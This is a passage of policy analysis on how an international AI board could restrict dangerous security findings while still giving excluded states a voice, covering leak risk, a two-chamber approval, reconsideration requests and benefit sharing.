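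With eight regional representatives, the same leak rate gives about a 15 per cent chance of a leak. A representative who may not tell neighbouring governments what the file contains can vote on their behalf but can't consult them properly. Members also have to accept the regional groupings. In the pandemic talks Pakistan spoke for one WHO region and India for another, but the IAEA puts both in the same area. India would be very unlikely to let a Pakistani official judge on its behalf whether a danger to Indian waterworks should stay secret.

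Excluded states could have a formal say without reading the restricted findings. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* summarises work by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who list the division of states into separate bodies that must each approve a decision as one feature of voting systems. A board might let its expert members impose a restriction for six weeks. Any extension would also need approval from a second chamber, made up of states that use the affected equipment. That chamber would be told the number of people at risk, the progress of the patch and the proposed end date. This arrangement would answer much of the objection about consent, but the chamber would have to trust the experts on how easy the attack was to copy, and its membership would reveal something about what equipment was affected.

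A right to ask for reconsideration is even easier to grant. A state that had received a notice could ask for a warning to go out sooner or a restriction to end, and people who had taken no part in the first vote would have to answer within, say, two weeks. If they missed the deadline, a delayed warning should go out, but the attack method should stay secret. A state could use repeated requests to extract details, so each state might get one request per finding unless the facts changed.

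Benefit sharing adds the least risk but costs the most money. Under the draft AI treaty, only the Council's members pay into the regular budget, so the United States and China would presumably have to fund the patches and engineers. Rich and poor countries have argued for well over a year about binding benefits in the pandemic annex, where the rich countries want the information to circulate freely. The founders of an AI board may find it easier to satisfy excluded states on secrecy than on money.
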